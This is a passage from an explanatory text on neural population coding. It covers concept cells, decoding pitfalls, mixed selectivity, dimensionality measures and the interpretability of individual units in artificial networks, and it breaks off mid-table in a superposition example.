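When Gerken and colleagues divided the film's frames at random into training and test data, the decoder's score for Summer was a nearly perfect 0.99. The score fell to 0.31 in a more careful test, which left at least 32 seconds between any training data and any test data.

With a random division, nearly every test frame has close neighbours in the training data. The decoder receives 1.6 seconds of spikes for each frame, so two samples taken 80 milliseconds apart share 95% of their spikes. They almost always share a label too, because a character on screen now was probably there a moment ago. The decoder can therefore succeed by matching a test sample to a nearly identical training sample and copying its label. This would work just as well if the cells did not respond to Summer, as long as their activity differed from one part of the film to another.

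The gap removes this shortcut, so the decoder has to rely on activity that goes with Summer in different parts of the film. Slower changes, such as a patient becoming drowsy, could in principle last longer than 32 seconds. To check for this, the researchers shifted the recordings relative to the film, which keeps slow changes intact but breaks the link with the picture. The score on the real data was still well above the score on the shifted data.

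The same problem arose when the researchers ranked cells by their usefulness. When the ranking data overlapped with the test data, the best 150 cells scored 0.52. With independent data, the score peaked at 0.38 with the best 500 cells. An earlier film study by other researchers had reported much higher scores without mentioning any gap, and Gerken and colleagues expect those scores were inflated.

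### Did the unresponsive cells do the work?

Removing the 46 cells that responded to the character Summer barely changed the decoder's score for her, and using only those 46 lowered it. For camera cuts, removing the responsive cells caused the largest drop in the score. Gerken and colleagues concluded that the medial temporal lobe represents characters with a population code and cuts with the activity of specific neurons.

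The contrast is less sharp when equal numbers of cells are compared. In the whole sample, the cells that responded to Summer did clearly better than the same number of randomly chosen unresponsive cells. The responsive cells were individually more informative, but there were too few of them for removing them to matter much.

*eLife* published the study with three reviews, which raise serious objections to the conclusion about characters. One reviewer pointed out that the test measured responsiveness, not selectivity. A cell that fires whenever anybody appears would count as responsive to Summer but would barely help distinguish her from Tom. The researchers agreed and said they would measure selectivity directly.

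The same reviewer saw no strong responses to characters in the data, so removing the "responsive" cells could hardly have hurt decoding much. In a 2007 study that used pictures of famous people, responsive cells provided all the information about which picture was on the screen. The film's actors were mostly unknown to the patients, and earlier work had found that familiar people are more likely to produce selective responses. Gerken and colleagues accepted that this could explain the difference. The film study therefore shows that a decoder can identify characters without strong concept cells, but it does not show that a decoder would make no use of such cells if they were present.

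Another reviewer asked whether a drop in firing would count as a response. It would not, so a cell that reliably fired less whenever Summer appeared was classed as "unresponsive". A third objection was that the analysis did not control for motion and other simple visual properties, which often change when a character appears. The researchers replied that their results for cuts suggest only parahippocampal cells follow such changes closely, but they had not measured motion separately.

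Another limitation is that the 2,286 cells came from 29 patients, with between 30 and 137 recorded in each. Decoders that used one patient's cells did worse than the combined decoder, and some scored close to zero for Summer. The combined result shows what information exists across the cells sampled from all 29 brains. It is still unknown how well a single brain could read the same information from its own, far larger population of neurons.

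### When the story changes

If a concept cell works like a label for a person, it should fire for that person in any setting. In rats and monkeys, cells in the hippocampus often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change. To test whether human cells do the same, Rey and colleagues had nine patients learn and recall four short stories, two about each of two people. In one story, the narrator travels at Christmas, visits the Iguazu waterfalls and runs into Jackie Chan.

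Of the 33 cells that distinguished between the two people or places, only one fired differently in the two stories about its preferred person or place. With 33 tests at a threshold of p < 0.01, chance would produce at least one such result about 28% of the time. When patients later told the stories from memory, the cells that still responded began firing before the patient said the person's name, and again the story made no difference.

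The researchers also checked the 704 cells that had not distinguished between the people, and none distinguished between the stories. A decoder using every cell in a session identified the person 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Bausch and colleagues found the same stability in concept cells but a different result for neighbouring cells. Their patients saw a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", followed by two pictures to compare. Of 3,109 cells, 597 responded differently to different pictures, and 524 of those were unaffected by the question. One fired for a biscuit whatever the patient had to decide about it. Another 127 cells responded to the question but not the picture, including one that fired during any picture if the question was "Older?". Only 50 responded to particular combinations of picture and question, such as a train when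 the patient had to judge brightness.

The cells that respond to a particular question also stand for something nameable, although screening with pictures alone would never find them. Rey and colleagues may have seen no equivalent because their stories changed only the background, whereas the questions changed what the patient had to do with each picture. Bausch and colleagues also had many more trials, which makes small effects easier to detect.

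Concept cells that ignore context seem better suited to storing facts than experiences. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* gives the example of a pupil who hears a teacher say that Paris is the capital of France. At first the pupil also remembers the classroom and the teacher's voice, but years later only the fact. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* draws the same distinction and reports other cells that responded differently to particular words if the patient had seen them a few minutes earlier. A cell that responded only to a word's meaning would have fired the same way both times.

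In *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, Kolibius, Roux and colleagues argue from recordings in 30 people that individual neurons bind together all the elements of one remembered event. Such a cell could be named something like "the time I met Jackie Chan at the waterfall". It would be as specific as a grandmother cell, but to an occasion instead of a person. Rey and colleagues looked for something very similar and did not find it.

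### Neurons that respond to words

Concept cells respond to names, so researchers have begun to study how neurons respond to ordinary speech. In *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, Yan and Hayden (2026) describe recordings of 498 neurons in 15 patients who listened to 47 minutes of stories from a radio show. The researchers used language models to represent each of the 7,346 words as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. They then fitted an encoding model to predict each neuron's firing from those numbers.

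Most neurons seemed to respond to many words with no common theme. Yan and Hayden call these neurons polysemantic, a term from research on artificial networks for a unit that responds to several apparently unrelated things. The nouns that a neuron responded to most strongly were often less alike than randomly chosen nouns. The average lifetime sparseness was 0.37, where 1 would mean firing for only one word. Simulated concept cells were much more selective.

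Neurons' preferences among words also depended on context, and in all 15 patients they differed more between stories than within a story. About a quarter of the neurons showed a preference only in a model that let the surrounding words change the neuron's response to the current word. Yet the relationships between words, measured across the whole group of neurons, stayed much the same from story to story.

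The two kinds of experiment would find different things even in the same neurons, so this result does not necessarily contradict the work on concept cells. Screening picks out the strongest responses to familiar things. A radio story about strangers may never mention anything that a given concept cell responds to strongly, and the encoding model would then describe only the cell's weak responses to everything else. Sparseness also varied widely across the neurons (mean 0.37, standard deviation 0.31), so some of them could have been highly selective.

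Speech also makes it harder to tell which word caused a response. The stories averaged about 2.6 words per second, so a cell that responds a third of a second after a word will often fire during the next one. To map each neuron's preferences, the researchers used the encoding model to predict responses to 50,000 nouns, most of which the patients never heard. They got the same results with a different encoding model that favours fewer, stronger preferences, which makes an artefact less likely. A more direct check would be to play patients the nouns that the model predicts will produce the strongest responses.

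Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025) also proposed, in *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, that a word's meaning lies in the joint activity of many neurons. Members of the same group have since studied bilingual patients. Yan, quoted by Baylor College of Medicine, concluded that meaning across two languages is "an emergent property of neural populations" and that there was no sign of cells that translate one word into another.

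Results from reading experiments fit the idea of concept cells better. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues found that cells that responded to a particular noun became active again when a pronoun referred back to it. The word "she" looks nothing like a name and refers to different people in different sentences, so a cell that responds to it only when it refers to a particular person must depend on what the reader has understood.

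Outside the medial temporal lobe, a neuron's selectivity may need a broader name. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* describes neurons in the left prefrontal cortex selective for word meanings, recorded in patients who were awake during surgery. In *Semantic representations in the prefrontal cortex*, Mash, Caprara and colleagues (2025) found neurons selective for particular domains of meaning in three people and two macaques. A name such as "food" covers far more than one person or object but is still short enough to test.

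### A sparse population code or something close to symbols

Some researchers think concept cells are close to localist symbols. A symbol should stay the same wherever it appears, and a concept cell responds to a person's face, their name, a memory of them and, at least in some cases, a pronoun that refers to them. Its response mostly doesn't depend on the story or the task. In the 2007 study with famous faces, a decoder needed only the responsive cells.

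The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that a cell can stand for one thing even if it also responds to others. In McClelland and Rumelhart's model of reading, the unit for one word becomes partly active for words that look similar, but it still stands for that one word. Researchers found that the Jennifer Aniston cell also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. On Bowers's view, the cell could still stand for Aniston even though Kudrow partly activates it.

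This defence works best when a cell responds much more strongly to one thing than to any other, and everything it responds to is related. It works less well for a cell with 50 preferences, because the cell's name then depends on which pictures the experimenter chose. It would fail for neurons like those Yan and Hayden describe, whose preferred words have little in common.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues themselves reject the grandmother-cell interpretation. They describe a sparse code in which each concept activates a small fraction of neurons, and related concepts activate some of the same ones. A cell that fires for both Aniston and Kudrow may help one bring the other to mind. The overlap also means that learning can change the name we would give a cell. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* mentions a case in which a cell for the Eiffel Tower responds to Jackie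 Chan because the actor evokes the concept of the tower.

The two views differ less than they seem to, because very few cells would be enough to identify a concept. Suppose again that each cell responds to a random 50 of 10,000 concepts. One active cell leaves 50 candidates. If a second active cell also responds to the right concept, the expected number of wrong candidates falls from 49 to about 0.25, and a third such cell brings it close to zero. In practice, cells that share one concept probably share related ones too, so the second cell might rule out the Eiffel Tower more easily than Lisa Kudrow. An observer would still need far fewer cells than the hundreds that gave the best score for Summer.

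It is harder to determine what the less selective majority of neurons contributes. Reber and colleagues showed that these neurons carry information about categories, and Gerken and colleagues found that they also carry information about characters in a film. Neither result shows that the rest of the brain uses this information. It could be a by-product of connections from the more selective cells, or it could make up most of the region's output.

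A better test would record the same cells in both kinds of experiment. Researchers could screen a patient's cells with pictures, label each responsive cell with the person it responded to, and then play a long film or recording that includes those people among many others the patient knows. If a cell's label predicted most of its firing during the film or recording, the case for near-symbols would be much stronger. If the cell fired just as often for people who were not in the screening, its label would mainly reflect which pictures the researchers chose.

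## How a population carries information that single neurons do not show

Neurons that reveal little individually can still be informative together, as the decoder for film characters showed. This is partly because each cell carries a little information, and pooling many cells cancels some of the noise. Neurons that respond to mixtures also let a neuron that only adds up its inputs respond correctly to combinations of events it could not otherwise tell apart, which pooling cannot do.

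### A rule that depends on two things

Suppose a mouse gets water for licking when a light or a tone is on, but not when both or neither are. One neuron fires 10 spikes per second when the light is on and 0 when it is off. Another does the same for the tone. If we plot one neuron's firing rate against the other's, the four combinations of light and tone fall at the corners of a square.

A linear readout multiplies each neuron's rate by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. It is a common simplified model of what the next neuron does. On the plot, the readout divides the square with a straight line. One line separates "light on" from "light off", and another separates "tone on" from "tone off". But the two conditions in which the mouse should lick are at diagonally opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the other two.

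The algebra gives the same answer. If the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is θ, the total must exceed θ for the light alone, so 10w₁ > θ, and for the tone alone, so 10w₂ > θ. Adding these gives 10w₁ + 10w₂ > 2θ. With neither present, the total is 0, which must not exceed θ, so θ is at least 0 and 2θ is at least θ. The total with both present therefore also exceeds θ, and the mouse licks when it shouldn't.

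Adding a third neuron that fires only when the light and tone occur together solves the problem:

| Condition | Light neuron | Tone neuron | Conjunction neuron | Light + tone − 2 × conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| light | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| tone | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| both | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A threshold of 5 on the last column now gives the right response every time. The third neuron adds a third axis to the plot and lifts one corner of the square off the page. A flat surface can then separate any two corners from the other two.

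A neuron has mixed selectivity when its firing depends on several variables. The mixing is linear if the effects add, as in a cell that fires 4 spikes per second for the light, 6 for the tone and 10 for both. That cell would not help the mouse, because a weighted sum that includes it is still a weighted sum of light and tone. To help, the mixing has to be nonlinear, meaning that the response to both differs from the sum of the separate effects.

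A neuron with no obvious name could replace the conjunction neuron, which stands for "light and tone together". For example, no short phrase describes a cell that fires 3 spikes per second with neither stimulus present, 7 with the light, 4 with the tone and 12 with both. If the light and tone neurons each fire 10 spikes per second when their stimulus is present and none otherwise, then 6 × light + 3 × tone − 10 × this cell equals −10 when exactly one stimulus is present and −30 otherwise. A threshold of −20 therefore separates the two cases. This works because the cell fires 12 spikes per second for both stimuli, whereas adding their separate effects would give 8. If that gap were very small, the readout would need large weights, which would also amplify the noise.

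*Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) extends this argument to many variables. A linear readout can produce a huge number of responses that depend on several variables if it receives input from neurons that respond to diverse, nonlinear mixtures of those variables, but many of these responses are impossible if the neurons are highly specialized. The readout can switch to another response by changing only its weights, while its input neurons stay the same.

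Averaging can hide a response that depends on a second variable, as with the earlier example of a cell whose response to a picture depended on running. A second neuron can make that information readable. For example, a mixed cell might fire 10 spikes per second when a light and a tone are both on or both off, and 0 when only one is on. If the tone is on half the time, the cell's average rate is 5 whether the light is on or off. A tone neuron, which fires only when the tone is on, doesn't respond to the light either. But the two cells together show whether the light is on, because it is on only when both cells are firing or both are silent.

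### Monkeys that had to remember two objects

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti, Earl Miller, Stefano Fusi and colleagues looked for these effects in recordings of 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember both in order. In some blocks of trials, it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In others, three objects appeared on a screen, and it had to look at the two it had seen, in the same order. The four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions.

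Many of the neurons mixed these variables nonlinearly. One responded to a particular object when it came first, and more strongly in the matching task. Another would be hard to describe in a short everyday phrase, because it responded mostly to two of the objects, and only when they came second in the looking task, after one particular first object.

The researchers then removed ordinary selectivity from the data. To erase selectivity for the task, for example, they added noise that made each neuron's average firing rate the same in both tasks but kept the differences between individual conditions. Early in the trial, a decoder could no longer identify which task the monkey was doing. Its accuracy rose well above chance as the monkey saw more objects, even though no neuron distinguished the tasks on average. More objects meant more combinations, and the neurons' responses to those combinations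 carried the information about the task.

The researchers also estimated how many of the 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible ways of sorting the 24 conditions into "yes" and "no" a linear readout could produce. The estimate for the monkeys' neurons approached that maximum after the researchers enlarged the population with artificial cells, which they made by swapping object labels in the real recordings. Simulated neurons that each followed one variable allowed fewer than 2⁸, or 256. Not all the neurons were recorded together, but the researchers combined them as if they had been and found that this made little difference to decoding.

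A population of grandmother-like cells, each firing for one of the 24 conditions, would also have reached the maximum. Rigotti and colleagues ruled this out for their data because most conditions activated many neurons, and the most selective cells contributed little to the result.

The monkeys made enough errors to analyse only in the looking task, which left 12 conditions and 121 neurons. The number of possible sortings was close to the maximum on correct trials but fell sharply on error trials. A decoder could still identify both objects just as accurately on error trials, so the monkeys apparently had not forgotten them. The difference between correct and error trials disappeared when the researchers subtracted the nonlinear part of each neuron's response, but remained when they subtracted the linear part instead.

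This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the monkeys needed the nonlinear mixture to choose correctly. The researchers argue that nonlinear mixing is especially sensitive to influences outside the task. A distracted monkey might therefore show a weaker mixture and make more mistakes without one causing the other.

### Two ways to measure dimensionality

Counting sortings is one way to estimate the dimensionality of a population's activity, roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies. The population's response to each condition is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and Posani and colleagues used two measures of how these points are arranged.

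The participation ratio describes the shape of the cloud. A standard calculation finds perpendicular directions through the cloud and gives each an eigenvalue, λ, which is the variance of the points along that direction. The participation ratio is

PR = (sum of the λ)² / (sum of the λ²)

Three eigenvalues of 5 give 225/75, or 3, because the points spread equally in three directions. Eigenvalues of 13, 1 and 1 give 225/171, or about 1.3, because nearly all the spread is in one direction. The formula is the Treves-Rolls sparseness again, applied to eigenvalues instead of firing rates, then multiplied by the number of eigenvalues.

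Shattering dimensionality is the fraction of balanced splits that a linear readout can decode from the points, where a balanced split divides the conditions into two equal groups. The four conditions in the mouse example have three balanced splits: light on or off, tone on or off, and exactly one present or not. With the points arranged in a square, the readout can decode the first two but not the third, so the shattering dimensionality is 2/3. Sixteen conditions have 6,435 balanced splits. This is half of the 12,870 ways to choose eight conditions, because choosing either group of eight gives the same split.

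The two measures can give considerably different results. Adding the conjunction neuron to the square raises its shattering dimensionality from 2/3 to the maximum of 1, but raises its participation ratio only from 2 to about 2.1. Even a small displacement out of the plane makes every split possible, as long as the noise is smaller than the displacement.

Some of the dispute about whether brain activity is high-dimensional comes from how dimensionality is defined. An essay in The Transmitter points out that the term has no universal definition, so the same activity can be high-dimensional by one measure and low-dimensional by another. The title of the *Nature* version of the mouse study, which Columbia's Zuckerman Institute gives as "Rarely categorical and highly separable", omits the preprint's phrase "always high-dimensional".

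### Populations across the mouse cortex

For the participation ratio, Posani and colleagues used the same 16 conditions as in their second test for clusters. These leave out the mouse's choice because some combinations involving choice hardly ever occurred. For instance, a mouse rarely turns the wheel the wrong way when the stimulus is on the side it expects. This is a general obstacle. In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues regard the advantages of nonlinear mixing as well accepted but say it is still unclear how to design experiments that test for it.

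The participation ratio rose from the primary sensory areas to the regions that anatomists rank highest, with a correlation of 0.75. The values ran from roughly 2 to 5, though 16 points can spread in up to 15 directions. Higher-ranked regions also distinguished more of the conditions. The researchers trained a decoder on every pair of conditions, merged any two it could not tell apart, and repeated this until it could distinguish all that remained. This left 5 conditions in the part of the somatosensory cortex that handles touch from the nose and all 16 in the secondary motor cortex.

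Regions with better-separated clusters had lower participation ratios (correlation −0.75). The preprint explains this by treating the data as a table with one row per neuron and one column per condition. If the neurons form k perfect clusters, all neurons in a cluster have identical rows, so the table has only k different rows. Its rank, the number of independent directions it contains, therefore cannot exceed k. A population of 500 neurons in three perfect clusters can represent only what three neurons could, though with less noise.

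Real clusters are looser, and the differences within them add directions. Posani and colleagues derived an upper limit on the participation ratio for clusters placed at random:

PRₘₐₓ = M·k(1 + σ²)² / [1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²]

M is the number of distinguishable conditions, k is the number of clusters and σ is the spread within each cluster. With 16 conditions and three perfect clusters (σ = 0), the limit is 2.4, and it rises to 6.6 when σ is 1. The limits calculated for each region predicted the measured ratios fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72 and a slope close to 1.

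That fit is less independent than it looks, because the researchers estimated the clusters and the dimensionality from the same recordings. The calculation also needs a value of k for every region, and k-means produces one even where the cluster test found no types. For most regions, the formula is therefore better evidence about how varied the neurons are than about any groups they form. Noise is also a problem, and *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, a study of how to estimate this geometry in the mouse, describes it as a major statistical challenge when neurons outnumber trials.

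Shattering dimensionality was about 0.9 or higher in nearly every region, from the primary visual cortex to the prefrontal cortex, and did not follow the ranking. The researchers tested 200 random splits per region and counted a split as decodable if a linear readout got at least 65% of trials right, where guessing would give 50%.

These scores are less informative for some regions than for others, because each region's test used only the conditions that could already be distinguished from its activity. Five conditions can be divided two against three in only ten ways, so a region with five has a much easier test than one with 16. The 65% threshold is also lenient, since an animal relying on a readout that just met it could still be wrong about a third of the time. The result shows that a weighted sum of neural activity carries some information about almost any grouping of the conditions.

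High dimensionality also doesn't rule out neurons that stand for nameable things. The argument about rank concerns types of selectivity. If 16 neurons each fired for a different one of the 16 conditions, the population would have the highest possible dimensionality, and each neuron would still stand for something nameable, though the name would be long.

### The cost for new cases

Those sixteen cells would generalise poorly. The same problem would arise if the mouse had four cells, one for each combination of light and tone. A readout trained to detect the light using only trials without the tone would put a positive weight on the "light alone" cell and a negative weight on the "neither" cell. Both cells are silent when the tone is on, so the readout would then give the same answer whether the light was on or off.

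The original square does much better, because a readout trained without the tone puts all its weight on the light neuron and so works just as well with the tone on. Researchers call this test cross-condition generalisation. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* illustrates it with shapes and colours. If shape and colour vary along perpendicular directions, a decoder that has learned to tell red circles from red triangles can also tell blue circles from blue triangles without further training.

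A population can, to some extent, both separate conditions and generalise across them. The three-neuron population in the table solves the "exactly one" task and also passes the generalisation test, because it still includes the light neuron. Generalisation becomes harder when the responses to particular combinations are much stronger than the responses that the combinations share.

Silvia Bernardi and colleagues reported in 2020 that some brain regions combine both properties. An earlier summary in the proceedings of the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) explains that a population could represent an abstract variable by discarding every other detail, but then it could represent only one. An arrangement like the square can represent several at once. The researchers found this arrangement in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the hippocampus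 of monkeys doing a task that repeatedly reversed what they had learned, and also in a simulated network trained by adjusting its connections to reduce errors. Posani and colleagues cite this work when they argue that a population can keep maximal shattering dimensionality without losing the ability to generalise.

Experience can produce this kind of code. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, monkeys learned a task in which colours signalled the context, blue or green in one set of stimuli and pink or khaki in another. At first, a neuron's preference for one context in the first set did not predict its preference in the second (the correlation was −0.15, not significantly different from zero). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, which made it somewhat easier to describe a neuron as preferring a context rather than an arbitrary colour. A decoder trained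 on one set could then identify the context in the other.

Learning can also make neurons carry more similar information. Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, followed populations in V4 while monkeys learned to discriminate between visual stimuli, and found that task information became more redundant across neurons. This seems to conflict with the Zuckerman Institute's statement that mouse neurons rarely duplicate one another's behaviour, though the species, regions and measures all differ. Redundancy allows fewer new combinations, but it lets a readout get the information it needs from almost any sample of cells.

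Higher dimensionality can even accompany worse generalisation in the same animals. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* reports an experiment that used high-frequency stimulation in monkeys to interfere with signals from the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps correct movements. Cortical activity before a movement became higher-dimensional, and readouts trained on some movement directions generalised less well to others. The stimulation disrupted a whole pathway, so it may have caused both changes separately.

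### Mixing inside a single neuron

Real neurons can do more than add up their inputs, which is almost all we have assumed the receiving neuron does. Most of a neuron's inputs arrive on its dendrites, branches that spread out from the cell body and can produce electrical signals of their own. Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* describes how Albert Gidon and colleagues, working on human cortical cells, found that a single compartment of a dendrite can compute "exclusive or", the "exactly one" rule that the linear readout could not compute. A brain with such cells could in principle solve the mouse's task without a separate conjunction neuron.

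Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that if dendrites did all of the important mixing, recorded firing rates could be low-dimensional, because the extra dimensions would stay inside the cells. They found high-dimensional firing rates, which counts against dendrites doing all of this mixing, but dendrites could still do some of it.

*Dendritic computation for abstract rule-based flexible decision-making* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, *Science*, October 2026) provides evidence that they do. Mice heard a tone and chose left or right for water, depending on whether the tone was high or low. The boundary shifted without warning, so some tones required opposite choices under different rules, and the mice had to infer the current rule from which choices earned water.

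The researchers recorded calcium signals in two parts of the same neurons, output cells in a deep layer of the auditory cortex. According to the abstract of the preprint, *Dendritic computation for rule-based flexible categorization*, the cell body mainly carried information about the sound, while the dendrites that reach towards the surface of the cortex carried the inferred rule. Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *China Science Daily*, add that both parts carried signals related to the mouse's choice.

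To test whether the dendrites mattered, the researchers used light to activate a class of inhibitory neurons that suppress dendrites. The choice signal in the cell body became significantly weaker. In a later article in the same newspaper, Ninglong Xu, who led the work, said that the two signals together produce an output far larger than their sum (Zheng, 2026). Zheng also reports that in the group's earlier experiments, which did not require mice to infer a rule, the signals in the dendrites and cell body had tended to match.

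These neurons illustrate how mixed selectivity might arise and what a spike recording leaves out. An electrode near one of these cells would pick up only its output, so a researcher could see that the cell's response to a tone changed with the rule, but not that the rule signal arrived through one part of the cell and the sound signal was strongest in another.

Xinhua's *Chinese team reveals how brain neurons support flexible decision-making* (2026) says the finding shows that a single neuron is a microcomputer. The experiment doesn't establish this. Suppressing the dendrites shows that they contribute to the choice signal, but the inhibitory neurons affect many cells at once, and the suppressed signal could have been passing around a network. The task also doesn't strictly need nonlinear mixing, because a linear readout can get the right answer every time by subtracting the current boundary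 from the pitch of the tone.

### Whether the brain uses what a decoder can find

A decoder can show that a set of recordings contains information, but not that any neuron in the brain reads it. High separability is weak evidence of use because it arises so easily. Posani and colleagues point out that random nonlinear connections already produce high-dimensional activity, so a network can have it before learning anything. The near-maximal scores across the mouse cortex may therefore reflect how the cortex is wired more than what the mice needed for this task. Fusi gave a reason such wiring would still be useful, telling The Transmitter that an animal with a flexible code does not have to relearn its representation each time it switches tasks.

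Comparing correct trials with errors gives better evidence. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* made this comparison in mice and found a pattern much like the one in Rigotti's monkeys. The mice saw a sample cue and then a test cue, and the combination determined whether a left or a right turn earned the reward. Neither cue alone was enough to determine the rewarded direction, so the task was equivalent to an "exactly one" rule. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex, a region that helps with navigation, carried 86% less information about that direction on error trials than on correct ones. Two visual areas showed smaller differences. The mice did not seem to have lost interest, since their errors were mixed in with correct trials and took about as long.

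This ties mixed information to behaviour more closely than a decoding score does, but it is still a correlation. To show that an animal uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the behaviour changes.

In 2019, James Marshel, Karl Deisseroth and colleagues activated chosen neurons in mice that had learned to distinguish two orientations of stripes. They first identified the neurons in the visual cortex that preferred each orientation. The neurons carried a light-sensitive protein, so the researchers could activate them individually with shaped laser light. When they activated a group that preferred one orientation, the mice responded as they would to stripes at that orientation. Once the group was large enough, it also set off activity in many other neurons with related preferences, and the resulting pattern resembled the one real stripes produced.

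The experiment shows that a mouse can act on the joint activity of a small set of cortical cells. But the researchers chose those cells by their preferred orientation, a property that is easy to name. The mice could have solved the task by pooling the activity of cells with similar preferences, so we don't know from this result whether they would also act on a pattern spread over cells with no shared preference.

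## How many units in artificial networks can be named

A unit in an artificial network is far easier to study than a neuron. Researchers can read its activity exactly for millions of inputs, test every other unit in the same way, and remove the unit from the network and then restore it. Yet published estimates of the share of units that a short phrase can describe range from under 2% to more than 90%. The studies used different networks, tools and standards for success.

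Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The result, called the unit's activation, corresponds to a biological neuron's firing rate, though in many networks it can be negative. Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. One part of each layer moves information between tokens. Another part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, contains the units that machine-learning researchers call neurons. Each layer adds its results to a list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

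### Ways to name a unit

To name a unit, researchers usually begin by running a large collection of images or texts through the network and listing the ones that activate that unit most. If the top twenty images all show dogs' snouts, they label the unit a snout detector.

For image networks, researchers can also start with random pixels and adjust them to raise a unit's activation, as they do with digital twins of visual neurons. These synthetic images can mislead. Many image networks learn from ImageNet, a collection of photographs with many cats and dogs. Gao (2026), in the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, explains that whiskers and fur can therefore appear in the synthetic image for a unit that responds to something else.

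Nobody can label hundreds of thousands of units by hand, so in 2023 researchers at OpenAI automated the work. They gave the language model GPT-4 passages of text with a unit's activation marked on every token, and had it write a short explanation of when the unit activates. A model then used only the explanation to predict the unit's activations on other passages. The explanation was scored by how well these predictions matched the actual activations. This is close to the test suggested earlier for the name of a V1 cell.

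All these methods describe what activates a unit. To find out how the unit affects the network's output, researchers ablate it, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measure what changes. If ablating the snout detector makes the network misclassify dogs but not cars, the label describes the unit's effects as well as its inputs.

A unit's inputs and effects can suggest different names. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a unit in a Llama language model that adds the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The unit's effect has an obvious name, which an automated description of its inputs had missed.

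Researchers call a unit with a single meaning monosemantic and a unit with several meanings polysemantic. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 paper, finds five criteria in use for "monosemantic": the unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or is hard to split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another.

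### Judging only the strongest inputs

A list of the inputs that activate a unit most makes the unit look more specialised than it is. Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 of a million passages. The 100 passages that activate it most are all about shipwrecks, but only a tenth of the other 9,900 are. Someone who read only the top 100 would label the unit "shipwrecks", but that label fits only about 11% of the passages that activate it. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a related problem in the language model BERT, where a unit could seem to have one clear meaning in one collection of texts and a different one in another.

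The opposite approach is to count every input. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained small networks to sort patterns of 500 ones and zeros into ten categories. They counted a unit as a local code for a category if its activations for that category did not overlap with its activations for anything else. For a unit that switches on for its category, the score is

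selectivity = (lowest activation for the category) − (highest activation for anything else)

and it has to be positive. Nobody can show a patient every possible picture, but Gale and colleagues could show their networks every pattern, so they could test a grandmother cell's defining property directly. Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units passed, although every network sorted the patterns perfectly.

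Dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of units at each step, increased the average number of local codes from 18 without dropout to 74 when 90% of units were switched off. Gale and colleagues suggest that local codes protect against the noise dropout creates. If 20% of units drop out, a fully distributed pattern always loses a fifth of its information, while a single dedicated unit is unaffected four times out of five, and the network can keep spare copies of it.

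Under this standard, a single exception disqualifies a unit, so a dog detector that missed one blurred dog would fail. A fair count has to fall somewhere between the counts the two approaches give, and it depends on how much a unit's weaker activations matter to the rest of the network.

### Named units before 2025

Early studies of image networks found many units that closely matched recognisable concepts. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues compared units' activations with pictures in which people had outlined the objects, and found units that matched dogs and airplanes. In 2021, a group at OpenAI reported units in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, that responded to the same person in photographs, drawings and pictures of the person's name. One unit responded to spiders, the written word "spider", and Spider-Man, both in costume and in comic-book drawings. These CLIP units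 are the closest artificial counterparts of concept cells.

Other units had no obvious theme. The best-known example is unit 55 in 4e, a late layer of the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1. It responded strongly to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues made it famous in their 2020 essay "Zoom In".

It was also unclear whether nameable units contributed more to a network's performance than other units. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues removed units from image networks and found that units selective for one category mattered no more to overall accuracy than unselective ones. Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy was too coarse a measure, because removing a selective unit could sharply reduce accuracy for a few categories. In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity and could reduce it considerably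 without reducing accuracy, so a network can apparently learn to do without much of it.

### Five features in two units

Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic units. In superposition, a network stores more features (properties of its input) than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published by Anthropic in 2022, shows that small networks can learn to do this.

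Suppose a network has to store five features in two units whose activations can be positive or negative. On a plot of one unit's activation against the other's, the network can place the features at the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
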